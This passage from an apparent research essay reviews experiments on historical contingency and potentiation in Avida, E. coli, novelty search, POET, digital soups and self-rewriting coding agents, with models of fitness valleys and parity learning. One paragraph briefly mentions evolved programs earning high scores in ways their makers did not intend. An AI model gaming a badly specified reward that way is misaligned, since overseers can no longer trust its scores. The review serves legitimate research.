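*An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution* (Ferguson, 2024) reports a much larger version of the experiment. The task was harder because a right turn could now come first, and learning evolved in only 50 of 4,000 populations. Ferguson and Ofria replayed all 50 lineages. The largest single-step gain in potentiation in each lineage ranged from 20 to 88 percentage points, with a median of 38, while the average replayed step changed it by about one point.

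Some rise was bound to occur. A lineage that evolves learning has to get from a potentiation of 1.25% to 100% somehow. If $P_t$ is the true probability of success after step $t$, then averaging over everything that might happen next gives

$$\mathbb{E}[P_{t+1} \mid P_t] = P_t$$

Gains in potentiation in some possible futures balance losses in others, so a researcher who studies only successful lineages should expect to see it rise. How it rose is more informative. A large part of the rise usually came in one step rather than through hundreds of small improvements. The evidence for this is strong in most of the lineages, with the largest gain significant at the 0.001 level in 32 of them. In nine others it passed only the 0.05 level, which is weak evidence because the step was picked as the largest of about 50.

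Ferguson looked for any feature that could identify the mutations behind these gains in advance, but found none. In 28 of the 50 lineages, the decisive mutation had no statistically significant effect on fitness, and in 15 of those the program performed identically before and after it on all 100 test paths. Of the other 22 mutations, 21 raised fitness and one lowered it by less than 1%, although Ferguson had expected most of the 50 to be harmful. In 43 lineages, the program's general type of behaviour, such as error correction, stayed the same.

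The result that matters most for prediction is that the probability of a capability evolving can rise steeply while behaviour and reward both stay the same. In nearly half of the lineages, the decisive step did bring a visible reward, but beneficial mutations are common in evolving populations, and nothing about these ones indicated that they would lead to learning.

A lineage can also have high potentiation and still never evolve the capability. Ferguson replayed ten lineages that never evolved learning. Seven never had more than a 6% chance of evolving it, but one reached 46% before losing its potential.

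### What a replay should start from

A lineage contains only the ancestors of the eventual winner, which affects the measurements. When a useful mutation first appears, only one program carries it, and that program may die before it reproduces. A neutral mutation has about a 1 in 3,600 chance of taking over a stable population of 3,600 by luck alone. The replays of learning removed the risk of losing the mutation this way, because each began with a single program or a population of its copies.

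In *Summarizing Populations*, Escondo and Ferguson (2026) measured how much the choice of starting point affects replay results. They evolved strings of 20 binary digits in which each digit's effect on fitness depended on nine others, and defined success as reaching the fittest possible string. They ran more than 176 million replays, using those started from an exact copy of the original population as the baseline. Replays started from the winner's ancestors consistently overestimated potentiation. Those started from the most common string of each generation underestimated it, because a promising mutation can exist for some time before it becomes common. Random samples of the population gave slight underestimates on average, and results varied more with smaller samples.

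By this reasoning, the Avida studies probably recorded the jumps too early and overstated their size for the population as a whole. This doesn't affect the finding that one mutation can greatly increase a program's chance of evolving the capability. The replays that started from a single ancestor are also the closer comparison for neural networks, which usually train without rivals to displace.

### Citrate use in *E. coli*

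The method began with experiments on bacteria. Since 1988, Lenski's laboratory has kept 12 populations of *E. coli* in flasks with a small supply of glucose, moving 1% of each population to fresh liquid every day and freezing samples every 500 generations. The liquid also contains about 12 times as many citrate molecules as glucose molecules. *E. coli* normally cannot grow on citrate when oxygen is present, and none of the populations did until one evolved the ability after about 31,000 generations.

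Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, traced the ability to a duplicated stretch of DNA. *E. coli* already had a gene for a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene was active only without oxygen. The duplication placed a copy of the gene beside a genetic switch that works when oxygen is present. The transporter was therefore a precursor that evolution had already rewarded under other conditions.

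This doesn't explain why the duplication took so long to succeed. In 2008 Blount, Borland and Lenski restarted evolution from 270 frozen clones, each grown from a single cell. Citrate use evolved again 17 times, from 13 of the clones, all from generation 20,000 or later. In the ancestor, mutations to citrate use were too rare to measure, at fewer than 3.6 in every 10 trillion cells per generation. Something in the population's history had made citrate use more likely to evolve, but researchers knew of no trait that identified the bacteria in which it had become more likely.

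Earlier mutations might have made the duplication more likely, or made it more useful once it occurred. Blount and colleagues tested the second possibility by inserting many copies of the rearranged DNA into the ancestor and three evolved strains. All four could then use citrate, but the strain from the branch that had produced the original citrate users grew much better on it than the other three, which grew poorly and erratically. The genetic background therefore affected how well the strains grew on citrate, although the researchers could not rule out that it had also made the duplication more likely.

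The first citrate users could barely grow on citrate. When Blount and colleagues rebuilt the original mutation, the bacteria took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate, but in the experiment they would have been transferred to fresh medium within a day. The mutation improved their competitive fitness by only about 1%. Further mutations, including extra copies of the rearranged segment, strengthened the ability. The population grew several-fold at around generation 33,000, so anyone measuring only population size would have dated the ability well over a thousand generations too late.

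In *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) found that adaptation to glucose had made the first step towards citrate use worse than it had been at the start, which complicates the idea that the population had steadily moved closer to using citrate. They inserted a single working copy of the transporter into the ancestor and into 23 later strains that could not use citrate. In the ancestor it seemed to give a benefit of about 1%, although the evidence for this was weak. It was harmful in 11 of the later strains, and in five of those it cut fitness by more than 20%.

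Two later changes reversed this. According to *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, some bacteria adapted to feed on acetate, a waste product released by their neighbours, which changed their metabolism so that access to citrate became slightly beneficial again. Mutations with large benefits also became rarer as the population adapted. A lineage with a 1% advantage would have lost out to much fitter competitors in the early generations, but later it could survive long enough to improve. A positive reward was not enough on its own, as with the small rewards that Nelson and Sanford tested in Avida.

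The chance of evolving citrate use rose far less steeply than the chance of evolving learning in Avida. As Ferguson notes, the largest increase in the 2008 replays was from 0 of 30 populations at generation 31,500 to 4 of 30 at generation 32,000, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in nine. The bacterial genome has more than 13 million possible single-letter changes, compared with roughly 9,000 one-step mutations in an Avida program, so any particular mutation is much harder to find. But large jumps do occur in living things. Ferguson cites experiments on the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* in which either of two single mutations raised the chance of evolving strong resistance to the antibiotic colistin from under 5% to over 70%.

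### The objection from direct selection

In 2016 Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich challenged the claim that citrate use had depended on a special history, and Minnich and Hovde restate the case in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (2025). When they gave *E. coli* citrate as its only carbon source, citrate users appeared within 12 to 100 generations, through the same kind of mutation as in Lenski's flask. When they repeated Lenski's procedure but transferred the bacteria weekly instead of daily, citrate users appeared after one or two transfers. They conclude that weak, intermittent selection caused the long delay in Lenski's experiment.

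They also point to a difference between strains. Their experiments used the K-12 strain and Lenski's used the B strain, which has a broken gene that normally helps the cell recover a molecule it gives up in exchange for citrate. Strain B therefore needs an additional mutation to use citrate fully. Minnich and Hovde put the chance of the rearrangement at about $10^{-5}$ and that of the additional mutation at about $10^{-9}$, which gives

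$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-9} = 10^{-14}$$

for both together. They estimate that about $10^{14}$ cells had lived by the time full citrate use evolved, so one success is roughly what they would expect without any special history.

Blount, Lenski and Losos reply briefly that isolating the new citrate users had "required prolonged, intense, and focused selection". The weekly transfer results fit this reply. If the earliest citrate users need more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate, daily transfers remove nearly all of their reward and weekly transfers restore it. Direct selection shows that citrate use evolves easily when it is well rewarded, but not how likely it was to evolve in flasks where it was barely rewarded.

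The multiplication is less convincing than the experiments. It depends on the chance of success being constant over time. If it were, clones from generation 5,000 should have produced citrate users about as readily as clones from generation 30,000, but every success in the replays came from the later part of the history. The strain difference supports the idea of potentiation more than it undermines it, since a strain with an intact recovery gene starts closer to being able to use citrate.

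Both sides' results make sense if potentiation depends on the reward scheme as well as the genome. A capability that is very unlikely to arise as a by-product can still appear quickly when it is rewarded directly. For AI developers, evidence that a capability is unlikely to arise as a by-product is therefore little reassurance that deliberate training won't produce it.

### Phage lambda and its changing host

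The chance of evolving an ability can also depend on the surroundings. Phage lambda is a virus that infects *E. coli* by attaching to a protein on the cell's surface. In 2012, Meyer and colleagues found that some populations of the virus evolved the ability to attach to a different protein, OmpF. They then replayed evolution with different combinations of viruses and bacteria. Blount, Lenski and Losos recount that the new ability depended on mutations in the bacteria, which had been evolving alongside the virus. In some combinations, Ferguson notes, the outcome was "all-or-nothing". Two identical viruses could therefore have very different chances of acquiring the ability, depending on the bacteria around them, and examining the viruses alone would not have revealed the difference.

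## Searches that reward novelty, or reward nothing

In most of the experiments described so far, the target capability earned a reward as soon as it appeared, even when the steps leading up to it did not. Researchers have also run searches that give no special reward for reaching the target, and a few that reward nothing at all. Some of these searches have reached targets that searches with direct rewards failed to reach.

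### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The usual approach is to reward each network for how close its robot finishes to the goal, with a score of $b - d$, where $d$ is the remaining distance and $b$ is a constant that keeps scores positive. Novelty search instead favours networks whose robots finish somewhere new. It repeats four steps:

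1. Run each network in the maze and record where its robot finishes.
2. Compare that point with the points other robots have reached, including those in an archive of unusual earlier results.
3. If the point is far enough from the others, add it to the archive.
4. Let the networks with the most novel results reproduce, with random changes.

The novelty score of a robot that finishes at point $x$ is its average distance from the $k$ nearest of those other points, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$:

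$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

Lehman and Stanley squared the distance, so a robot that finishes ten units from all its nearest neighbours scores 100, and one that finishes one unit away scores 1. The score does not depend on where the goal is. The researchers checked whether a robot had reached the goal only to know when to stop.

They compared the two rewards on two mazes, and added a third version that chose parents at random:

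| What the search rewarded | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing close to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Finishing somewhere new | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

The hard maze has dead ends that lead close to the goal, and the real route first takes the robot further away. A network that starts along the real route therefore scores worse on closeness than one stuck in a dead end, so rewarding closeness penalises a precursor that novelty search rewards. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) reports a similar gap in an even more deceptive maze, where novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs and search for the goal succeeded in none.

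These results show that the reward can be unrelated to the target. They don't show that a capability can appear without rewarded steps, because novelty search rewards every step that leads somewhere new. Novelty search also depends on a limited number of new things to do. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, robots could earn novelty by wandering into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and rewarding closeness to the goal succeeded in only 2 of 100.

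The researchers also had to decide which differences between robots counted as new. When they treated any two robots that finished equally far from the goal as identical, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. Recording each robot's position 200 times along its route did not significantly hurt performance. Performance depended on whether the measure could distinguish a robot on the real route from one in a dead end.

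### Images that nobody set out to make

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw a set of images, each drawn by a small network of mathematical functions, and picked the most appealing ones as parents of the next generation. Visitors could publish a result, and others could continue from it. One chain of choices passed through images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and reached a convincing skull after 74 generations.

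Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six images evolved with the site's software and made each one the target of an automatic search. The search used the same type of network and the same evolutionary algorithm, but rewarded images for resembling the target. They ran each search 20 times, for up to 30,000 generations per run.

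| Target | Generations in the original discovery | Runs that re-evolved it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 of 20 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 of 20 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 of 20 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 of 20 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 of 20 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 of 20 |

A lack of attempts does not explain the failures, since each automatic run could try 4.5 million images, whereas the original skull lineage involved about 1,100, at 15 per generation. Even the successful runs produced clumsy solutions. The re-evolved crescents used about 20 functions on average, compared with seven in the original.

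Woolley and Stanley argue that a better formula for comparing images would make matters worse. In the original lineage of the eye, the first seven or so generations of images look nothing like an eye, so an accurate measure of resemblance would reject them. Visitors kept these images because they liked them. The precursors of the eye and the skull were therefore rewarded, though not for resembling the final image, and the search relied a good deal on visitors' taste.

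The comparison is weakened by Woolley and Stanley's choice of targets that people had already found. Picbreeder produced the skull once, and they call re-evolving it from scratch "virtually impossible", even for a human. Nothing here suggests that a second Picbreeder would produce another skull. They reply that the site reliably produced interesting images of some kind, including a car, a dolphin and an apple. That is a reasonable defence of the method, but it is a different claim, because a search with no target can be very likely to produce something remarkable while being very unlikely to produce any particular thing.

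### Moving solutions between tasks

A search can also pursue many tasks at once and let progress on one help with another. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) did this in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, using a simulated two-legged walker on obstacle courses. POET starts with flat ground and keeps up to 20 courses, each paired with its own neural network. It repeatedly makes altered copies of courses whose networks already do well, and discards any copy that looks far too hard or too easy. It trains each network on its own course and periodically tries it on the others. If a network from another course does better than the course's current network, it replaces the current one.

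When Wang and colleagues trained new networks directly on five of the courses that POET had created and solved, every attempt failed. The best scores ranged from 13.6 to 39.6, and success required 230. The networks had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle, because falling over lost them 100 points. The researchers then tried a conventional curriculum, which gradually made the course harder and closer to the target. With the same computing budget, networks trained this way often solved the easiest group of target courses but fell well short on the harder ones.

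One of the transfers shows how the method works. A network on flat ground had learned to shuffle in a crouch, which was good enough there. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping and eventually learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved the upright walker back to the flat course. After further training there, it scored 349, while the croucher reached only 309 with the same amount of computation. Training on flat ground alone had never rewarded standing up enough for the network to learn it. In a separate test, the croucher barely changed after another 3,000 iterations of training.

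As with Picbreeder, the comparison with direct training is biased towards POET, because Wang and colleagues picked the courses after POET had solved them. In a fairer test, they switched off the transfers and let POET create its own courses without them. This version never solved a course in the most difficult category, while all three full runs did. POET also rewarded progress on every course, so it is further evidence for precursors that were rewarded for something else, but not for unrewarded ones.

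### Self-copying programs from random code

Finding a capability that arose with no designed reward requires looking at something more basic than walking. Avida experiments start with a program that can already copy itself, but in *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) tested whether copying could arise in a "soup" of random code.

Their main experiment used 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, in a language with ten instructions. In each epoch, the computer joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and split the result in two again. Programs could overwrite themselves and their partners. The researchers set no task and did not score the programs. In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the population within 16,000 epochs.

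The takeover was abrupt because the number of copiers can double every epoch, if each one overwrites one other program. At that rate, a single copier could in principle fill the soup of 131,072 ($2^{17}$) programs in 17 epochs, after thousands of epochs in which nothing obvious had happened. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that the number of epochs a takeover needs is typically proportional to the logarithm of the soup's size. On a grid where programs could meet only their neighbours, copiers spread outwards in a wave and took much longer.

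Copying also creates a reward. Before the first copier, a program could not make its contents more common, so whatever it contained was soon lost or scrambled. Once copying starts, the more reliable copiers displace the others, as in Avida, and natural selection begins. Only the steps up to the first copier lacked this kind of reward.

The 2024 paper concluded that copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and one another, not through chance alone. Some of the same researchers have since revised this conclusion. To gauge how large a step the first copier was, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a self-copying program directly, without waiting for it to take over, and counted how many programs they had to test before finding one.

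| Source of the programs | Average number tested per self-copier found |
|---|---|
| Programs interacting in a soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte value 64 also made common | 94,000 |

Uniformly random programs were about six times slower than the soup at finding a copier, but random programs with a better mix of bytes were more than ten times faster. Interaction was therefore not an especially good way to find copiers, but it was needed for them to spread. When the researchers blocked programs from building long sequences from pieces they had copied earlier, copiers still appeared but no longer took over, so someone checking only for a takeover would have missed them.

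A copier apparently needed little to come together by chance. There are about 17 million possible three-byte sequences, and finding a copier among uniformly random programs is only slightly harder than guessing a particular one. Copiers have not appeared where copying takes more code. The shortest copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, was 60 bytes long, and in a modified version it was 25. Neither soup produced a copier in billions of executions, although one inserted by hand often took over quickly. In a variant of the language Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, almost every run had a takeover within 1,000 epochs. As the arithmetic of many steps predicts, unrewarded assembly works when it is short, and the jump to EQU in Avida without simpler rewards was evidently too long.

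In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) added tasks to a soup of this kind. They divided 524,288 random programs into 32 groups and gave each group a different polynomial to compute. Programs that computed their polynomial correctly became more likely to interact with others, but they still had to evolve a way to copy themselves. The first successful copiers used all 32 bytes of their code for copying, and as they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. Later copiers needed only a few bytes, which left room for arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks rose.

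When 5% of pairings could cross from one group to another, programs that had solved simpler polynomials became starting points for solutions to more complex ones. Without crossing, no group got beyond straight-line formulas, the simplest type. Devoting the entire population to a single polynomial also worked badly, even when Cicala and colleagues gave partial credit for answers that were numerically close. Partial credit for the target evidently could not replace rewards for simpler tasks whose solutions contained useful parts. Evolving the copying mechanism was not an advantage in itself, since a version with built-in copying solved more of the harder tasks.

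### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Researchers have applied the same ideas to AI agents, so they can check whether a good agent had worse-scoring ancestors. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a coding agent edits its own program. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The Darwin version tests each change instead of requiring a proof. The language model inside the agent stays fixed while the code around it evolves, such as the agent's editing tools and its procedure for checking work.

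In each cycle, the system picks a parent agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies records of its own test attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and archives it if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. Over 80 cycles, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

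The best agent's lineage includes two dips, at cycles 4 and 56, where an agent scored worse than its parent. But these dips are weaker evidence that harmful steps can be useful than Covert's experiments in Avida. Most agents faced at most 60 problems. With 60 problems and a 40% success rate, the standard error is about 6 percentage points, so a small dip can be chance. Zhang and colleagues also didn't restart the search from the parents to see whether it would have succeeded without the dips.

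The researchers ran a version without the archive, and it produced worse agents. That version always continued from its latest working agent, however poor, so a single bad change could hold back every later agent. The result shows that being able to return to earlier agents helps. Testing whether building on worse agents also helps would require comparing the original system with one that always continues from the best agent so far.

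The Darwin Gödel Machine rests on the assumption that an agent with a better coding score is also better at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which a group at the Saudi university KAUST presented in 2025, challenges this. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), its developers identified a mismatch between an agent's benchmark score and its potential for self-improvement. They therefore judge an agent by its clade, the biologists' term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. If the members of agent $a$'s clade have together solved $S$ test problems and failed $F$, the estimate of its potential is

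$$\hat{C}(a) = \frac{S}{S + F}$$

If an agent solves 20 of 50 problems and its two offspring solve 35 of 50 each, their combined success rate is 90/150, or 60%. If another agent solves 25 of 50 but its two offspring solve only 15 of 50 each, the combined rate is 55/150, or 37%. The first agent is the better one to build on, even though it scores lower on its own test. To account for the uncertainty in small samples, the system draws a random value from the range of plausible success rates for each clade and expands the agent with the highest draw.

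This measure is closely related to potentiation, since both are based on what comes out of a starting point. It has the same practical drawback, since nobody can calculate it for a new agent until that agent has had descendants. Later systems try to get around the mismatch in other ways. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents rewrite both their task code and the procedure they use to improve themselves. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes another system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewing agent gives additional feedback on each task before the full test, which amounts to adding a reward for intermediate progress.

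### Archives and selective reporting

One objection is that ordinary model training works differently. Novelty search rewards diversity, and POET and the Darwin Gödel Machine preserve many alternatives. Ordinary training usually keeps no such alternatives, so a change for the worse is likely to be lost before a second change can make it useful.

The objection is correct about penalised precursors, and these experiments give little reason to expect ordinary training to preserve them. Reinforcement learning can use archives, but developers have to add them. Wang and colleagues cite Go-Explore, a game-playing method that stores promising game states and returns to them to explore further. It greatly improved scores on two games with very rare rewards.

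The objection is weaker when the precursors were rewarded for a different task. POET had to transfer skills between networks because each course had its own network. A language model uses the same weights to predict recipes, proofs and computer code, so a component it learns for one is already available for the others. This argument rests on how the systems are built, and experiments on evolving walkers can't confirm it.

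Selective reporting is harder to correct for. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 stories of evolving programs that surprised their makers, chosen from 90 submissions for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing surprising happened, so the stories show that such surprises occur but not how often. Selective reporting also hides surprises. Lehman and colleagues note that most never reach a journal, because researchers treat them as bugs to fix or as distractions from the question they were studying.

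The experiments with fixed numbers of runs are more informative, and several include failures: the maze without outer walls, the SUBLEQ soups, and the 60% of soups in which no copier took over in the time allowed. But researchers chose the tasks in these experiments too, and Lehman and Stanley designed their hard maze to mislead a search for the goal.

Many of the collected surprises are also poor evidence for unrewarded abilities. One of Lehman and colleagues' four categories covers badly specified rewards, where a program earned a high score in a way the researcher had not intended. In those cases the reward favoured the surprising behaviour from the start, but the researcher had not noticed.

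## Mathematical results on searches that see only the final score

Because researchers choose the tasks in these experiments, the results can't show how hard unrewarded steps are in general. Mathematical models can show this for whole classes of problems, but only under assumptions that real evolution and training may violate. Models of evolution give the expected wait for a set of mutations that helps only once it is complete, while models of neural networks give a minimum amount of training.

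### Two mutations that help only together

Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, consider a population of $N$ individuals that reproduce without sex. Ordinary individuals have a fitness of 1, those with only the first mutation have $1-\delta$, and those with both mutations have $1+s$. The first mutation occurs at a rate of $\mu_0$ per individual per generation. In individuals that already carry it, the second occurs at a rate of $\mu_1$. When one individual has just acquired the first mutation, the probability that its descendants will acquire the second and take over the population is

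$$p \approx \frac{-\delta + \sqrt{\delta^2 + 4\mu_1 s}}{2}$$

This simplifies to $\sqrt{\mu_1 s}$ if the first mutation is neutral or nearly neutral, and to $\mu_1 s/\delta$ if it is clearly harmful. New carriers arise $N\mu_0$ times per generation, so the expected wait is $1/(N\mu_0\, p)$ generations. Iwasa, Michor and Nowak had reached nearly the same formula for $p$ in 2004. Biologists call the process stochastic tunnelling because the population crosses a dip in fitness that most of its members never enter.

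The square root arises because a few families of carriers happen to last a long time. A neutral mutation usually dies out within a few generations, but with a probability of about $1/T$ its carriers last for $T$ generations and number about $T$ by then. Such a family offers roughly $T^2$ opportunities for the second mutation. A family that lasts $1/\sqrt{\mu_1 s}$ generations is very likely to succeed, and the chance of lasting that long is about $\sqrt{\mu_1 s}$. A harmful mutation almost never spreads to many more than $1/\delta$ individuals, so it offers far fewer opportunities.

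The table assumes a population of 100,000 in which each mutation occurs once in ten million births and the two together raise fitness by 10%. For comparison, the first row assumes that each mutation raises fitness by 10% on its own.

| Effect of the first mutation alone | Chance that a new carrier's line succeeds | Expected wait in generations |
|---|---|---|
| Raises fitness by 10% | 1 in 10 | 2,000 |
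| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million |
| Lowers fitness by 1% | 1 in 1 million | 100 million |
| Lowers fitness by 10% | 1 in 10 million | 1 billion |

Getting both mutations in a single birth would take about ten billion generations. If the first step is neutral, the wait is 500 times longer than if it is rewarded, but 10,000 times shorter than for getting both mutations at once. If the first step reduces fitness by 10%, the wait is only ten times shorter than for getting both at once, because carriers of the first mutation die out within about ten generations. Both kinds of first step are unrewarded, but the wait is a thousand times longer with the harmful one.

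The formula applies when the lucky families remain a small minority, which in the neutral case here requires a population well over 10,000. In a smaller population, the first mutation can spread to the whole population by chance before the second one appears. If $\delta$ is below about $1/N$, selection is too weak to matter, and a slightly harmful mutation behaves like a neutral one.

Avida breaks some of these assumptions, since programs compete mainly with their neighbours and the reward for EQU is huge, but the formula still gives a rough estimate. Any particular change to one instruction has a probability of about 1 in 10,000 per copy, and the grid holds 3,600 programs. If every program with both mutations succeeds, a particular pair takes about 300 generations when the first mutation is neutral and about 14,000 when it halves fitness. The runs by Lenski and colleagues lasted about 16,000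 generations. They were therefore long enough for such a pair to appear even when the first mutation reduced fitness, as at step 110 of their main lineage. The populations rewarded only for EQU needed a much longer series of mutations without reward, and none of them evolved EQU.

### Longer gaps and easier alternatives

If success takes $K$ mutations and every intermediate stage is clearly harmful, the chance for each new carrier of the first mutation becomes

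$$p \approx s \prod_{j=1}^{K-1} \frac{\mu_j}{\delta_j}$$

With the mutation rates in the example and a 1% loss of fitness at each stage, requiring a third mutation makes success 100,000 times less likely. If the intermediate stages are neutral and the population is in the millions, requiring a third mutation makes success only about 30 times less likely. Van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1999), in *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics*, likewise found that the wait depends much more on the number of mutations needed than on the fitness lost along the way. A trapped population is therefore most likely to escape along a neutral path or, if there is none, across the narrowest fitness valley, even if a wider one is shallower.

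The timing of mutations also matters. If mutations arrive only in bursts, at $k$ times the usual rate for $1/k$ of the time, the average rate is unchanged, but a combination of $n+1$ rare mutations arises about $k^n$ times as often. *Punctuated mutagenesis promotes multi-step evolutionary adaptation in human cancers* applies this reasoning to tumours, which often need several mutations to progress.

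All these waiting times assume that no easier improvement is available. *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* (Ochs and Desai, 2015) adds a rival mutation that helps immediately but rules out the better combination. If this mutation is as common as the others in the example and raises fitness by 1%, the neutral pair has less than a 1% chance of taking over, although it raises fitness ten times as much. Ochs and Desai found that the simpler mutation was most likely to prevail in populations of intermediate size. Small populations can cross the valley by chance, and very large ones produce so many mutants that the better combination may appear before the simpler mutation has spread.

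Some evidence suggests that genes cross shallow fitness valleys in nature. Nelson and Grishin (2019), in *How Often Do Protein Genes Navigate Valleys of Low Fitness?*, simulated a protein fragment of 16 amino acids under conditions like those in human mitochondria. Over the equivalent of six million years, about 3% of the gene copies they sampled had crossed a valley that would lower fitness by about 0.6% in a population of 2,500. They extrapolate that the share would be about 10% for longer fragments. But in the deepest valleys, the later mutation mostly restored a similar amino acid at the same position, so those crossings repaired damage and produced little that was new.

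### Neutral networks

In the models above, a neutral mutation is useful because it is one part of a particular combination. Neutral mutations can also help more generally, by moving a population to genomes where a single further mutation can have different effects. The decisive mutation in lineage A of the learning experiments, at step 484, did this without changing fitness.

Biologists have studied the process most closely in RNA. An RNA molecule is a string built from four kinds of chemical letters. It folds into a shape that largely determines what the molecule does. Many different strings fold into the same shape. Where single-letter changes connect these strings, they form a neutral network, and a population can wander across it without any change in fitness. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* describes simulations in which populations evolved in epochs. One shape dominated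 for a long time, and fitness stayed flat while the strings that produced the shape kept changing. Fitness then jumped when a mutation in one individual produced a fitter shape.

Wandering of this kind makes dead ends less common. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, give a formula for the case in which every shape has a random fitness. If a neutral network borders $\epsilon$ other shapes, a population on it is stuck only if its own shape is the fittest of the $\epsilon+1$, which has a probability of

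$$P(\text{dead end}) = \frac{1}{\epsilon + 1}$$

A network that borders three other shapes is a dead end a quarter of the time, and one that borders 99 is a dead end 1% of the time. Sumedha, Martin and Wagner found in *New structural variation in evolutionary searches of RNA neutral networks* that changing one letter of a string can produce many shapes that are not close to the original. But they also found that shapes most mutations leave intact can offer fewer new possibilities.

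The benefit depends on having enough neutral mutations. According to *Chance and Necessity in Evolution*, strings that use only two of the four letters have too few, and populations of them stay trapped. Even when an exit exists, a population may never find it. Srivastava and colleagues discuss a model of simulated body forms called Biomorphs, in which 32% of evolutionary walks were still wandering on a neutral network after a million steps. The other 68% ended at a peak, and very few populations reached the target.

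Which new shape a population finds depends partly on how many strings produce it. Srivastava and colleagues describe simulations in which common shapes, those produced by many strings, appeared orders of magnitude sooner than rare ones. A common shape could take over even when a fitter but rarer one was also accessible. If neural networks behave similarly, the abilities most likely to emerge without reward are those that a network can implement in many ways, whether or not they are the most useful.

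### The parity problem

The standard example of an all-or-nothing task for neural networks is parity. Each input is a row of $n$ bits, written as +1 or −1, and the answer depends on a secret set $S$ of $k$ of them:

$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i$$

The learner gets random strings of bits, each with its answer, and has to work out which bits determine the answer. The answer is +1 if an even number of those bits are −1, and −1 otherwise.

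Finding some of the relevant bits does not help at all. Let $T$ be any smaller set contained in $S$. When the parities of $S$ and $T$ are multiplied together, every bit in $T$ appears twice and cancels out, because $x_i^2 = 1$. The average over all inputs is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\chi_S(x)\,\chi_T(x)] = \prod_{i \in S,\; i \notin T} \mathbb{E}[x_i] = 0$$

since each leftover bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1. A learner that has found nine of ten relevant bits, and uses them in any way it likes, still gets only half of its answers right. As Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, point out, all wrong guesses are indistinguishable, so the learner cannot tell whether it is getting closer.

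If ten of 100 bits are relevant, there are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ possible sets of ten. A computer that checked a million sets per second would need about 200 days to try them all. If each correct bit earned credit, the computer could find the bits one at a time in at most 955 checks (100 for the first bit, 99 for the second and so on down to 91 for the tenth), which would take about a thousandth of a second.

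Gradient descent does not have to guess one set at a time, but it still needs a signal. The gradient depends on how the right answers correlate with quantities that the network computes. If $g$ is any such quantity, scaled so that its average square is 1, then its squared correlations with all the different parities add up to no more than 1:

$$\sum_S \mathbb{E}[g(x)\,\chi_S(x)]^2 \le 1$$

Because this is spread over $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ candidates, the typical correlation with the right one is at most about $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$. Random variation between batches of examples easily hides a signal that weak.

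Abbe and Sandon made this kind of argument precise in 2020. According to Cornacchia and Mossel, Abbe and Sandon's result implies that gradient methods with limited precision need at least $n^{\Omega(k)}$ computational steps to learn parity, whatever the network's architecture and starting weights. The exponent $\Omega(k)$ grows at least in proportion to $k$, the number of relevant bits.

The bound applies to a type of learner, and the examples themselves contain enough information to identify the right set. Each error-free example rules out about half of the remaining sets, so around fifty would normally be enough. Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the answer quickly from about $n$ examples. Abbe and Sandon constructed a network that learns parity by gradient descent on small batches, but its design is nothing like the networks people use.

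Searches can also cross short gaps. If three of 100 bits are relevant, there are only 161,700 possible sets of relevant bits. Ordinary networks can learn parities with few relevant bits, and internal measurements show progress before the score improves.

### Staircase functions and leaps

Parity is hard because nothing short of the full answer earns credit. Many functions are more forgiving. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare two functions of the same three bits:

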